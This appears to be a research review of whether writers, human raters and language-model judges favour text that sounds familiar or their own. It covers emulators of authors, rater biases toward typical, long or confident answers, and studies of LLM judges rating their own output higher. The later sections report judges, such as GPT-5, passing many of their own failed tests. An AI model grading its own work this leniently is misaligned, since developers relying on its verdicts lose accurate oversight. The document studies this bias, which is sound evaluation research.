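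The philosopher Gary Ostertag thinks the apparent quality came from the readers. In *Meaning by Courtesy* (2023), he argues that interpreting a text means working out what its author meant to communicate, and that a language model doesn't mean to communicate anything. Any coherence or novelty in its output is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". He also worries that readers will miss falsehoods and inconsistencies in generated text, because they normally assume that an author wrote in good faith, so they trust a text's claims and expect them to fit together.

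The AUTOGEN researchers reply that a text can have a literal meaning regardless of what anyone intended, and that models learn from huge numbers of texts by people who did intend something. They mainly argue that a user who checks and approves a generated text takes responsibility for it, and so supplies the missing intention even without changing a word.

The point about literal meaning seems to answer the claim that there is nothing to assess, since an argument with a false premise is unsound whether or not anyone meant it. But it doesn't answer Ostertag's worry about trust. And the appeal to checking works only if the checking is good, which is in doubt when the person checking the text is also the person it imitates.

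Ostertag's worry may be even stronger in that case. Readers fill gaps in an argument from what they already know, and the original author knows which premise normally goes there. If the emulator leaves out a step, the author may supply it without noticing and credit the text with it. This could happen even if the author took no pleasure in the familiar style. A colleague from another field would be more likely to ask where the conclusion came from.

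Two other critics, Laacke and Gauckler, pointed out that a personal model may reproduce the prejudices, blind spots and fallacies in a scholar's papers. The AUTOGEN researchers think this is probably right, but say that people writing by hand have the same problem and that language models could help to look for such weaknesses. Their reply ends with a sentence that one of their own models wrote and that they say they endorse. It recommends that academics and models create work together, as the researchers had recommended throughout. Their endorsement shows that the model had learnt their position, but it is hardly an independent check on that position.

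### Suggestions in a writer's own style

Authors who write with a model's help judge its sentences by keeping or rejecting them as they go. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used these judgments to compare personalised suggestions with generic ones. Nineteen professional writers each submitted about 200 words of their own work. They later wrote two short passages with suggestions from GPT-4, which had the writer's sample to imitate in only one of the two sessions. The order was random, and the writers learned how the sessions differed only after completing both.

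Most writers preferred the personalised tool. One compared it to a partner who energises you, and many felt they had less rewriting to do. Yet they did not accept its suggestions more often. The acceptance rates differed by about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points (p = 0.790). The writers also asked for suggestions about equally often with both tools.

The researchers asked the writers to compare the tools, then told them which was personalised and asked more questions. Some of the stated preference may therefore reflect the label. The acceptance rates don't have this problem, but 19 writers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The writers also differed a great deal. One accepted 71% of the personalised suggestions and 20% of the generic ones, and another accepted 67% and 41%, so some of the others must have accepted the generic suggestions at a higher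 rate.

The personalised suggestions also may not have sounded much like the writers. The researchers showed 30 keen readers work by six of the writers and asked how well each passage written with AI preserved the author's voice. Passages from the personalised sessions averaged 3.30 out of 5, and those from the generic sessions averaged 3.37. Two hundred words may be too short a sample to imitate, or the writers may have edited both sets of suggestions until they sounded right. If the two tools produced similar sentences, the equal acceptance rates are weak evidence of how a writer would treat a good imitation. A writer may also accept a sentence because it moves a story forward, so acceptance is at best a rough measure of quality.

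### What experienced writers prefer when they don't know the source

Developers can get a much closer imitation by training a model on an author's complete works. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Marilynne Robinson and Kazuo Ishiguro, in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models received the same instructions and the same 20 sample excerpts for each author. The researchers also fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, separately on the books of each of 30 living authors.

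The same 28 writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and machine passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. They judged which was better written and which was closer in style to the real author's passage, shown alongside. No writer judged their own work. The table gives the share of pairs in which most judges chose the machine's passage.

| Judges and question | Model given 20 excerpts | Model fine-tuned on the author's books |
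|---|---|---|
| Writers: better written | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Writers: closer in style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers: better written | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay readers: closer in style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The writers had preferred the human passages by a wide margin, but after fine-tuning they chose the machine's in 56 of 90 pairs. Likeness to the author and perceived quality rose together, as one would expect if sounding like an admired author makes prose seem better. But fine-tuning changed several things at once. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that it may have removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had helped writers recognise machine prose, which would improve a passage regardless of whose style it resembled.

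The experiment also differs from blind self-review. The human-written passages were imitations too, so the result doesn't show that the machine wrote better than the authors themselves. None of the 50 authors judged an imitation of their own work. And the judges assessed the quality of literary prose, which can be good without containing a valid argument.

The judges' written reasons suggest that ease of reading mattered more to the lay readers than to the writers. Lay readers often said that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow, and one complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. The writers more often cited imagery, syntax and the narrator's point of view, and they agreed with one another much more than the lay readers did.

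A few weeks later, the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them pairs in which they had chosen the machine's passage over another writer's. Some attributed these choices to ease of reading. One said they had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". Another said that readers of short passages without context sometimes respond more positively to whatever feels smoother or more polished at first glance. Both explanations fit the theory of processing fluency, but the writers gave them after the upsetting discovery that they had preferred a machine's writing. In choice-blindness experiments, people also gave confident reasons for choices they had never made, so these accounts are weak evidence of what influenced the writers.

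Many of the writers were upset by the results. One felt "pretty horrified", and another was more disappointed at having chosen the machine themselves than at seeing other judges do so. Several lost confidence in their ability to recognise machine writing. One asked what part of their work could not be imitated. An author who learns that they gave top marks to an imitation of their own writing may react the same way and want to change the grade, so it matters whether they grade it before or after learning the source.

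Readers may also guess who wrote a text from how easy it is to read. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by a machine. They found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. This tendency was weaker among people who received feedback on their guesses. The machine texts were not imitations of the reader's writing, but an author who made the same assumption might mistake a smooth imitation of their own writing for a human colleague's work, or even for something they had written and forgotten.

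### How closely current models can imitate an ordinary person

Famous novelists are an easy case because they have published a lot and their styles are unusually distinctive. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on more than 400 everyday writers of news articles, emails, blogs and forum posts. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to write. The researchers then used software that was about 90% accurate on human writing to judge whether two texts had the same author.

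The software accepted only 17% to 21% of the imitations of bloggers. It accepted about 95% or more of the imitations of journalists and email writers, but it also accepted 93% to 94% of the news articles and about 85% of the emails when the models were given no samples. It was probably responding largely to the topic, or to the conventions of news and email. For blogs, the samples roughly doubled a low acceptance rate. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

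These results are consistent with those of Chakrabarty and Dhillon, whose experienced writers also judged the human imitations closer in style when the models had only excerpts. They judged the models' imitations closer after the models were trained on whole books, which contained on average 583 times as much text as the prompts. Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning because most people can't supply enough writing for it. A researcher with several books and decades of papers has about as much writing to supply as the novelists, while a doctoral student is closer to the bloggers. Wang and colleagues used no human judges, and their models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may imitate a writer better from five samples.

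Another method has a general model write the first draft and then changes its style. *Small Is Enough* (2026) gave each user a small trained add-on that rewrites machine-edited text to sound more like that user. Several language models then rated how machine-like the results were, from 0 to 10. Human paragraphs averaged 3.47, the machine-edited versions 6.85 and the rewritten ones 5.34, so rewriting removed a little under half of the difference. The models did not agree well, and one of them rated every kind of text between 6 and 8. The ratings also did not measure whether the text sounded like a particular person. But if such rewriting left the argument intact, researchers could use it to present the same argument in two people's styles.

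### Nobody has crossed style with soundness

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study in which people blindly rated imitations of their own writing. The closest was *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), in which people edited text from a language model and judged how well the result captured their own style. Their judgements correlated with a software measure of stylistic similarity, which suggests people can perceive their own style with some accuracy. But they knew where the text came from, because they had just written or edited it, and the questions were about style and usability rather than reasoning.

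None of the experiments with personal models varied style and soundness separately. That would require sound and flawed arguments, each written in the author's style and in someone else's, and the author would have to grade all four kinds without knowing the source. The Dennett experts saw different arguments in roughly one style. The creative writers saw the same content in different prose, but that content included no arguments. If an author gave a high grade to a paper by a model trained on their writing, we could not tell from these experiments how much of the grade was due to the paper's reasoning.

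## How much human raters reward typical text

People have compared or graded a very large number of AI answers, mostly to help developers rank and train their models. Unlike authors in a blind self-review, these raters aren't reading imitations of their own writing. But there are enough ratings to estimate how much people reward predictable wording when two answers are equally correct.

### From choices to scores

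Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical way of collecting choices. While a user chats with a model, the software occasionally offers a side-by-side comparison of two answers to the same message, one from the current model and one from another, with the models' names hidden. The user chooses the left answer or the right one, or marks both as good or both as bad, and only then learns which model wrote each answer.

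The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each competitor has a score, and its chance of winning depends only on how far its score is above or below its opponent's:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring side a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives it an 88% chance. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

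Leaderboards use this formula to compare models, and developers use the same formula in training to compare individual answers. They fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model also learns any preferences that raters hold for bad reasons.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that all raters have the same taste, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists as one of the method's statistical problems. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while annotators in two other datasets rate them lower. The researchers predicted annotators' choices better when they modelled each annotator's style preferences separately.

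### An estimate of typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, gave the name typicality bias to raters' tendency to prefer more predictable text when correctness is equal. They describe the reward for an answer as

reward = true merit + α × log-probability under a base model + noise

A base model has learnt to predict text from an enormous body of writing but has not been trained on human preferences. Log-probability is surprisal with the sign reversed, so it is higher for more predictable text. The weight α measures how much raters reward predictability, and it is zero if predictability doesn't affect their ratings. The noise term depends only on the question, so it cancels out in a comparison between two answers to the same question.

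To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these pairs and found that the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using the base model Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

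Suppose two equally correct answers differ in surprisal by 0.5 nats per token (a nat is the natural-log unit, about 1.44 bits). The less typical answer then has about 1.65 times the perplexity of the other. At α = 0.57, the more typical answer leads by 0.285 points, so raters should favour it about 57% of the time, or between 55% and 59% given the uncertainty in α. A gap of 0.5 nats is not unusual, since the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 among the matched pairs.

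Zhang and colleagues also analysed all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and adjusted for those differences. This gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

A shift from 50% to 57% is small for a reader choosing between two answers, but training can magnify it. At the theoretical optimum of the usual training method, the odds of one answer over another equal the base model's odds multiplied by e^(reward difference ÷ β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.285 multiplies the odds by about 17. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few answers, such as the same coffee joke whenever someone asks for one. Real training may stop short of the optimum, but an emulator trained on its original's grades could still exaggerate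 mannerisms the original mildly favours.

### The other datasets

Zhang and colleagues then looked at four more datasets, using five smaller base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the researchers counted how often the preferred answer was also the more predictable one. They report rates 4 to 12 points above the 50% expected by chance, but the individual results range from 51.6% to 61.7%. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest result is consistent with no preference for predictable answers.

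These results are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer estimate. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset, and another mixes human and machine labels, so only two contain purely human preferences. The results also lack a control for correctness, so raters may have preferred predictable answers because they were right. For example, "Paris" is both the correct and the most predictable answer when asked for the capital of France.

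Larger base models generally agreed with the raters more often. This could mean that they measure typicality better, or that they know more and so assign higher probability to good answers. An earlier anonymous version of *Verbalized Sampling* presented the same percentages as a sign that base models agree with human preferences before anyone trains them to. If so, the percentages reflect the models' ability to recognise a good answer as much as a bias in the raters.

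### Whether predictable text was easier to read

Zhang and colleagues cite mere exposure and processing fluency as reasons to expect the bias, but their analysis includes no reading times or reports of how easy the answers felt. They assume that text a base model can predict easily is also easy for raters to process. Several other things could produce the same α.

Clear organisation makes an answer both more predictable and more helpful, because it prepares the reader for each sentence. Longer answers also tend to have a higher average log-probability, because language models usually predict later words better with more context, and raters tend to like long answers anyway. The reported fit adjusts for correctness but not for length. Answers with the same correctness rating can also differ in completeness, relevance or tact, which all affect how helpful they are.

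Bad answers among the least predictable ones could also explain the positive α. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which is mainly about AI judges, cites research in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. In that research, sampling less probable words increased incoherence more than novelty. If some HelpSteer answers were garbled, raters who marked down only those would produce a positive α without favouring familiar prose over unusual but competent prose.

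The correctness ratings could make the estimate of α too high or too low. Because the ratings are coarse, the more predictable answer in a matched pair might be slightly more correct, which would make the estimate too high. But if raters mistake ease of reading for correctness, a predictable answer can be less correct and still get the same rating. Matching on that rating would then hide part of their bias toward typical text and make the estimate too low.

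HelpSteer therefore gives good evidence that raters reward predictable text beyond what their own correctness ratings explain, but much weaker evidence that they do so because the text is easier to read.

### Typical of the web or typical of one person

Text that is typical for a base model resembles what many people write, but an author with a compressed or eccentric style may write very little of it. A positive α means that ordinary raters would lower the score of a faithful imitation of such an author, whereas the worry about blind self-review is that the author would raise it.

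*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a theoretical paper, comes closer to the personal case. It models raters as having an implicit probability distribution over texts and tending to prefer the text that is more probable under it. One version of the rule averages log-probability over length, because total probability falls as a text gets longer. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this rater has α = 1 and no separate sense of merit, and the rater's own distribution replaces the base model. Such a rater would choose the more familiar of two texts 62% of the time if its average log-probability were 0.5 nats per token higher.

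Nobody can read the distribution out of an author's head, but a base model fine-tuned on the author's prose would be a rough substitute. Replacing the base model with this one would test whether the original rewards text that is typical of themselves. The best version would keep both measures:

lead of text A = difference in soundness + α × difference in general predictability + δ × difference in personal predictability

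Personal predictability here means a text's average log-probability per word under the tuned model minus the same average under the base model. The invented sentence about proxies that fail under heavy optimisation averaged 6 bits of surprisal per word under the base model and 3 under the tuned model, so its personal predictability is 3 bits per word. A stock phrase that is equally predictable under both models would score zero.

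A positive α with δ near zero would mean that the original likes smooth prose, whoever it sounds like. A positive δ would mean that the original prefers their own style, especially if δ was close to zero when colleagues judged the same texts. A researcher who used only the base model could miss this preference for their own style, because if the original's phrasing is rare on the web, the two preferences have opposite effects and may partly cancel.

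The emulator would be a bad measuring model because it would tend to assign high probability to its own output. Even a separate tuned model would learn the author's opinions along with the author's style, so it would assign high probability to the author's habitual mistakes, and δ would include the author's agreement with them. Comparing two versions of the same argument in different styles would avoid this.

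### Length

Length has the best-documented effect on human ratings of any surface feature. In Scale AI's data, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Many long answers presumably deserved to win because they contained more. In medicine, though, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria.

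Experts show this bias too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged AI-written legal work. The researchers had instructed a model to write each piece at one of three levels of quality. The better piece was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the researchers regenerated the weaker piece in 300 pairs to make it longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged their pairs again.

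The lawyers preferred the better piece in 70.3% of these pairs before the weak piece was lengthened, and in 43.7% afterward. If being longer helps a piece as much as being shorter hurts it, the better piece would win 57% of the time at equal length, and length accounts for about 13 points of its original 20-point advantage over chance. However, the lengthened piece may have contained more useful analysis, so some of the drop could be a fair response to better work.

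In direct comparisons, lawyers chose the piece intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored the pieces separately against detailed criteria written by legal experts, that piece scored higher only 54.2% of the time. Comparisons also took less than half as long. But some of their apparent accuracy may have come from the lawyers' preference for longer work, because the longer piece in the original pairs was almost always the one intended to be better.

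### Confident and friendly wording

A confident tone can also make an answer seem more correct. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements about whether answers contained errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people had more confidence in an answer when its explanation sounded more certain or was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

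Hedging may improve people's judgement even as it lowers their ratings. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people read messages from a partner placing puzzle pieces and rated whether each placement was correct. With generic messages, ratings averaged 77.6 out of 100 and were almost identical for right and wrong placements. With hedged messages, the average was only 56.1, but people rated right placements 27.7 points higher than wrong ones. The gap was 16.8 points with more detailed messages that had no hedges, so part of the improvement probably came from the detail.

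Moderate confidence can be more persuasive than high confidence, though. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and confidence of answers in an experiment with 304 people. Detailed answers with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also changed beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides. A writer who often hedges with phrases like "this probably fails when" may find an imitation of their work with the same hedges more credible than a blunter text.

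People also tend to prefer friendly answers. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, used a language model to classify the tone of answers on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The number of emojis made almost no difference once the researchers controlled for other features.

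Raters sometimes penalize poor presentation more than factual errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual mistakes got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. When the researchers had qualities such as accuracy scored on separate scales, AI judges became noticeably better at judging factual accuracy, but crowdworkers did not improve significantly. Asking an original to rate style and soundness separately may therefore not be enough to stop one rating from influencing the other.

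*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A good emulator's answers will usually match those beliefs.

### How leaderboards adjust for style

Leaderboards deal with these preferences by adding them to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group behind Chatbot Arena did this:

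P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's lead in strength + γ × style difference))

LMSYS estimated γ, the weight on style, together with the models' strengths. If long answers win more often regardless of which model writes them, γ accounts for that advantage and the strength scores exclude it. LMSYS measured length as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then rescaled the results so that the weights for different features were comparable.

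| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Lists had a large weight in the regression, but adding answer length cut it by almost three quarters. Long answers contain more lists, and people were mainly responding to the length. Controlling for length could similarly shrink the estimate of typicality bias. The style adjustment also moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th in the rankings and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Those models are now old, but Scale AI used the same method in 2025, with answer length, formatting and loading time as its style features.

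A regression doesn't show why people prefer something. Scale AI found that users favoured answers that took longer to load, and suggests that they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. But *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, warns that fast answers may seem more fluent and reliable.

Adjusting for style can also remove real merit. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses a similar regression to correct for length in automatic evaluations, and treats length as an undesirable influence on the verdict. But LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, two attempts to remove the influence of length from reward models made the models worse at predicting people's preferences, and more than doubled their failures on questions where people wanted a longer answer.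 Likewise, if an original's style includes defining every term before using it, adjusting for style would remove the credit it deserves for those definitions.

This method also has trouble separating familiar style from strength when one of the writers is an emulator. A leaderboard can separate length from strength because every model writes both short and long answers. But nearly all of an emulator's texts will sound like its original, while few by other people will. If the original keeps choosing the emulator's texts, a high strength score for the emulator and a high weight on familiar style would explain the choices equally well. More choices of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, but choices between arguments rewritten in someone else's style could.

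## Language models that prefer their own text

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others, and sometimes its own as well. Many such judges show self-preference, meaning they score their own output above equally good output from others, even when they aren't told who wrote what. Like the original author in a blind self-review, the judge has no memory of writing the text, because each request to a model normally starts fresh.

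Experimenters can test a model in ways they can't test a person. With many models, they can measure how predictable a text is to the judge itself by looking at the probability it assigns to each word. They can also show the judge the same text under a true or a false authorship label, and repeat the test thousands of times without the judge remembering earlier readings, as a person might.

### Recognition or predictability

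Two papers from 2024 proposed different causes of self-preference. One of them, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), linked it to models recognising their own text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then compared their own summaries with those by people or other models. In separate runs, the researchers asked each model which summary it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time.

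The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both were right more than 90% of the time. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same pattern. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't by itself prove that recognition causes the preference.

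Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that LLM judges favour text with low perplexity. They compared eight models' verdicts with those of human voters on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight models.

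For six of the models, the researchers could also measure perplexity. Most of these judges favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. After accounting for perplexity, whether the judge had written an answer made little difference in four of the six. One interpretation is that a model favours its own text only because that text is usually the most predictable to it. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, and all these models are now several generations old.

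If the bias depends on recognition, a judge should favor a good imitation of its writing only when it mistakes the imitation for its own work. If the bias depends on predictability instead, the judge should favor the imitation almost as much as its own text.

### When better work looks like favouritism

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judged the same pairs of answers, one by each model. Qwen chose its own answer 52.3% of the time, Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time, and a panel of three other models chose Qwen's 54.5% of the time. By the panel's standard, Qwen underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama alone would suggest slight favouritism.

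Chen and colleagues therefore measure bias as the rate at which a judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which the panel picks them. Their panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, so it is a useful but imperfect standard. Incompetence can also look like bias on this measure. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time, so if the panel picks that answer only 8% of the time, the judge's measured bias is 42 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, scored 41.7 points when paired with a model 140 times its size, so it may have been guessing.

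Another remedy is to compare several judges on the same writer. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared answers by pairs of families. No judge saw its own output, only output from its relatives. The share of support that a judge gives a family can be written as

support = average + quality of the writer's family + affinity between judge and writer

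Comparing different judges' support for one family cancels the quality term, but comparing one judge's support for different families does not. The table shows how much the choice of comparison matters, with support as a percentage.

| Family | Own judge's support for the family | Same judge's average support for other families | Other judges' average support for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 |
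| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did, and the average across the four families was 6.7 points. Comparing the first column with the second makes the Qwen judge seem to favour its family by 16 points and the Yi judge seem neutral, because Qwen's answers were popular with every judge and Yi's were unpopular with the others. That comparison mostly tracked the quality of the answers, with which it had a correlation of 0.95.

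Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made a similar comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it, and all eight favoured their own answers. A small part of this gap arises because a model that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down. If all eight do this equally, each raises its own answer by about 1.07 positions, and the other models' demotions of that answer account for the remaining 0.15 or so.

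Comparing how different judges rate the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but a judge may still favour its own answer because it agrees with the content, including any mistakes.

### Tasks with an answer key

When a computer or an answer key can check the answers to a task, researchers can look only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own answer in 82% of such cases on one set of tasks and 44% on another. A high figure shows that the judge is unreliable about its own failures, but it might be just as unreliable about other models' failures.

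Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, correct for this with a ratio. In rubric-based grading, the judge decides whether an answer meets each of several specific requirements, such as passing a particular software test. The ratio is

share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that the judge passes

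A ratio of 1 means that the judge is as lenient with its own output as with other models' output, and a ratio above 1 means that it is more lenient with its own. A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The comparison excludes other models from the judge's family.

On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. The rate was about 20 times as high for its own programs, even though every requirement was objective and a computer could check it.

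Even with an answer key, some of this gap may reflect real differences in quality, because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot than a weak one's. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the twelve judges as a group found hard to mark, compared with 19% for the much weaker Gemma 4B. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, using only tests that both programs had failed. A large gap remained, with ratios from about 5 to 12 and wide margins of error, though GPT-5's faults may still have been subtler on these tests.

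Open-ended questions leave more room for doubt. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cite research by Roytburg and others that attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality. A judge that can't tell which answer is better will often choose the wrong one, which will sometimes be its own.

### Testing the two explanations again

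Pombal and colleagues also tested the 2024 explanations on nine models whose internal probabilities they could read. To test predictability, they sorted the texts each judge graded into four groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each group. If predictability explained all the self-preference, the ratio should fall to about 1 among equally predictable texts. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each text and compared the texts it labeled as its own with the rest.

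| Task | Ratio among the most predictable quarter of texts | Ratio for own texts the judge recognised | Ratio for own texts it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Health questions | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

In the most predictable quarter of texts, self-preference was clear on coding, very small on health questions and absent on following instructions. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own texts to be informative. Even within a quarter, a judge's own text could be more predictable than the others, so the coding result doesn't rule out some influence of predictability. For the health questions, the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the standard instead of an answer key.

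Recognition made a large difference on coding, where judges were more lenient on programs they claimed as their own and harsher on those they failed to claim. But judges may claim a program because they already think it is good. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) finds that stronger models recognise their own text better partly because they attribute text they rate highly to themselves. A judge that mistakes a faulty program for a good one may therefore be more likely to both pass and claim it. Researchers also ask about authorship in a separate run, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model identifies the author while grading.

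Predictability played a larger role in the family comparison. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens in a relative's answer about twice the probability, on average, that they gave tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, lowering the odds advantage of a relative's answer from about 35% to 12%.

The 61% reduction in bias may not be due to wording alone, because predictability also partly measures agreement. The researchers describe the reduction as a statistical association and don't claim to have found the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that perplexity only partly predicted judges' preferences between answers in different languages, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same difference in perplexity, one judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one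 than over another English one.

### Whether taste follows writing

If judges prefer text they would be likely to write, training that changes a model's writing should also change which text it prefers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this on two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their base versions through later stages of training. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

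Training made the models' writing more predictable but barely changed the judges' preferences. Per-token surprisal, measured with a base model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower for the trained OLMo-2 models' stories than for the base version's, and about 24% to 25% lower for the trained Zephyr models' stories. When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though an increase of up to about five points remains possible on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

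This counts against the idea that a model's preferences automatically follow its writing, but it doesn't test self-preference directly, because no judge evaluated stories from its own model family. The researchers also measured predictability with base models, so their measure could have missed a large increase in how predictable a story was to a trained judge.

The two authors had trouble making stories less predictable without making them worse. They increased the randomness of the writing, then scored stories blind for coherence. Four altered stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while the four ordinary stories all scored 5. One altered story described a river on a map and then denied that the river had existed for centuries. A judge that preferred the predictable stories in these pairs would often have been right.

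### Labels without a style to recognise

Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 items for a story from the same list of 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as events, characters and settings. Each model did this 30 times, and the models then judged one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Since every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, no model's writing style could influence the scores. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

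Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, but some models made selections that nearly every judge scored highly. After the researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points. With all ten judges included, it was 0.18 points, but this was no longer significant when the analysis allowed the degree of bias to differ between judges. Bias varied greatly between judges in that analysis, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge was unbiased.

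Chae and colleagues argue that the result counts against familiarity as an explanation, since each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. However, they didn't measure perplexity, and familiarity with a set of choices may influence a model less than familiarity with wording. The experiment shows that self-preference can disappear when style is absent and quality is controlled, but not how much style would have added.

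The researchers then paired the judge's selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally in blind review. They showed each selection once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as another language model's. Scores were 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label, whether or not it was true. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's.

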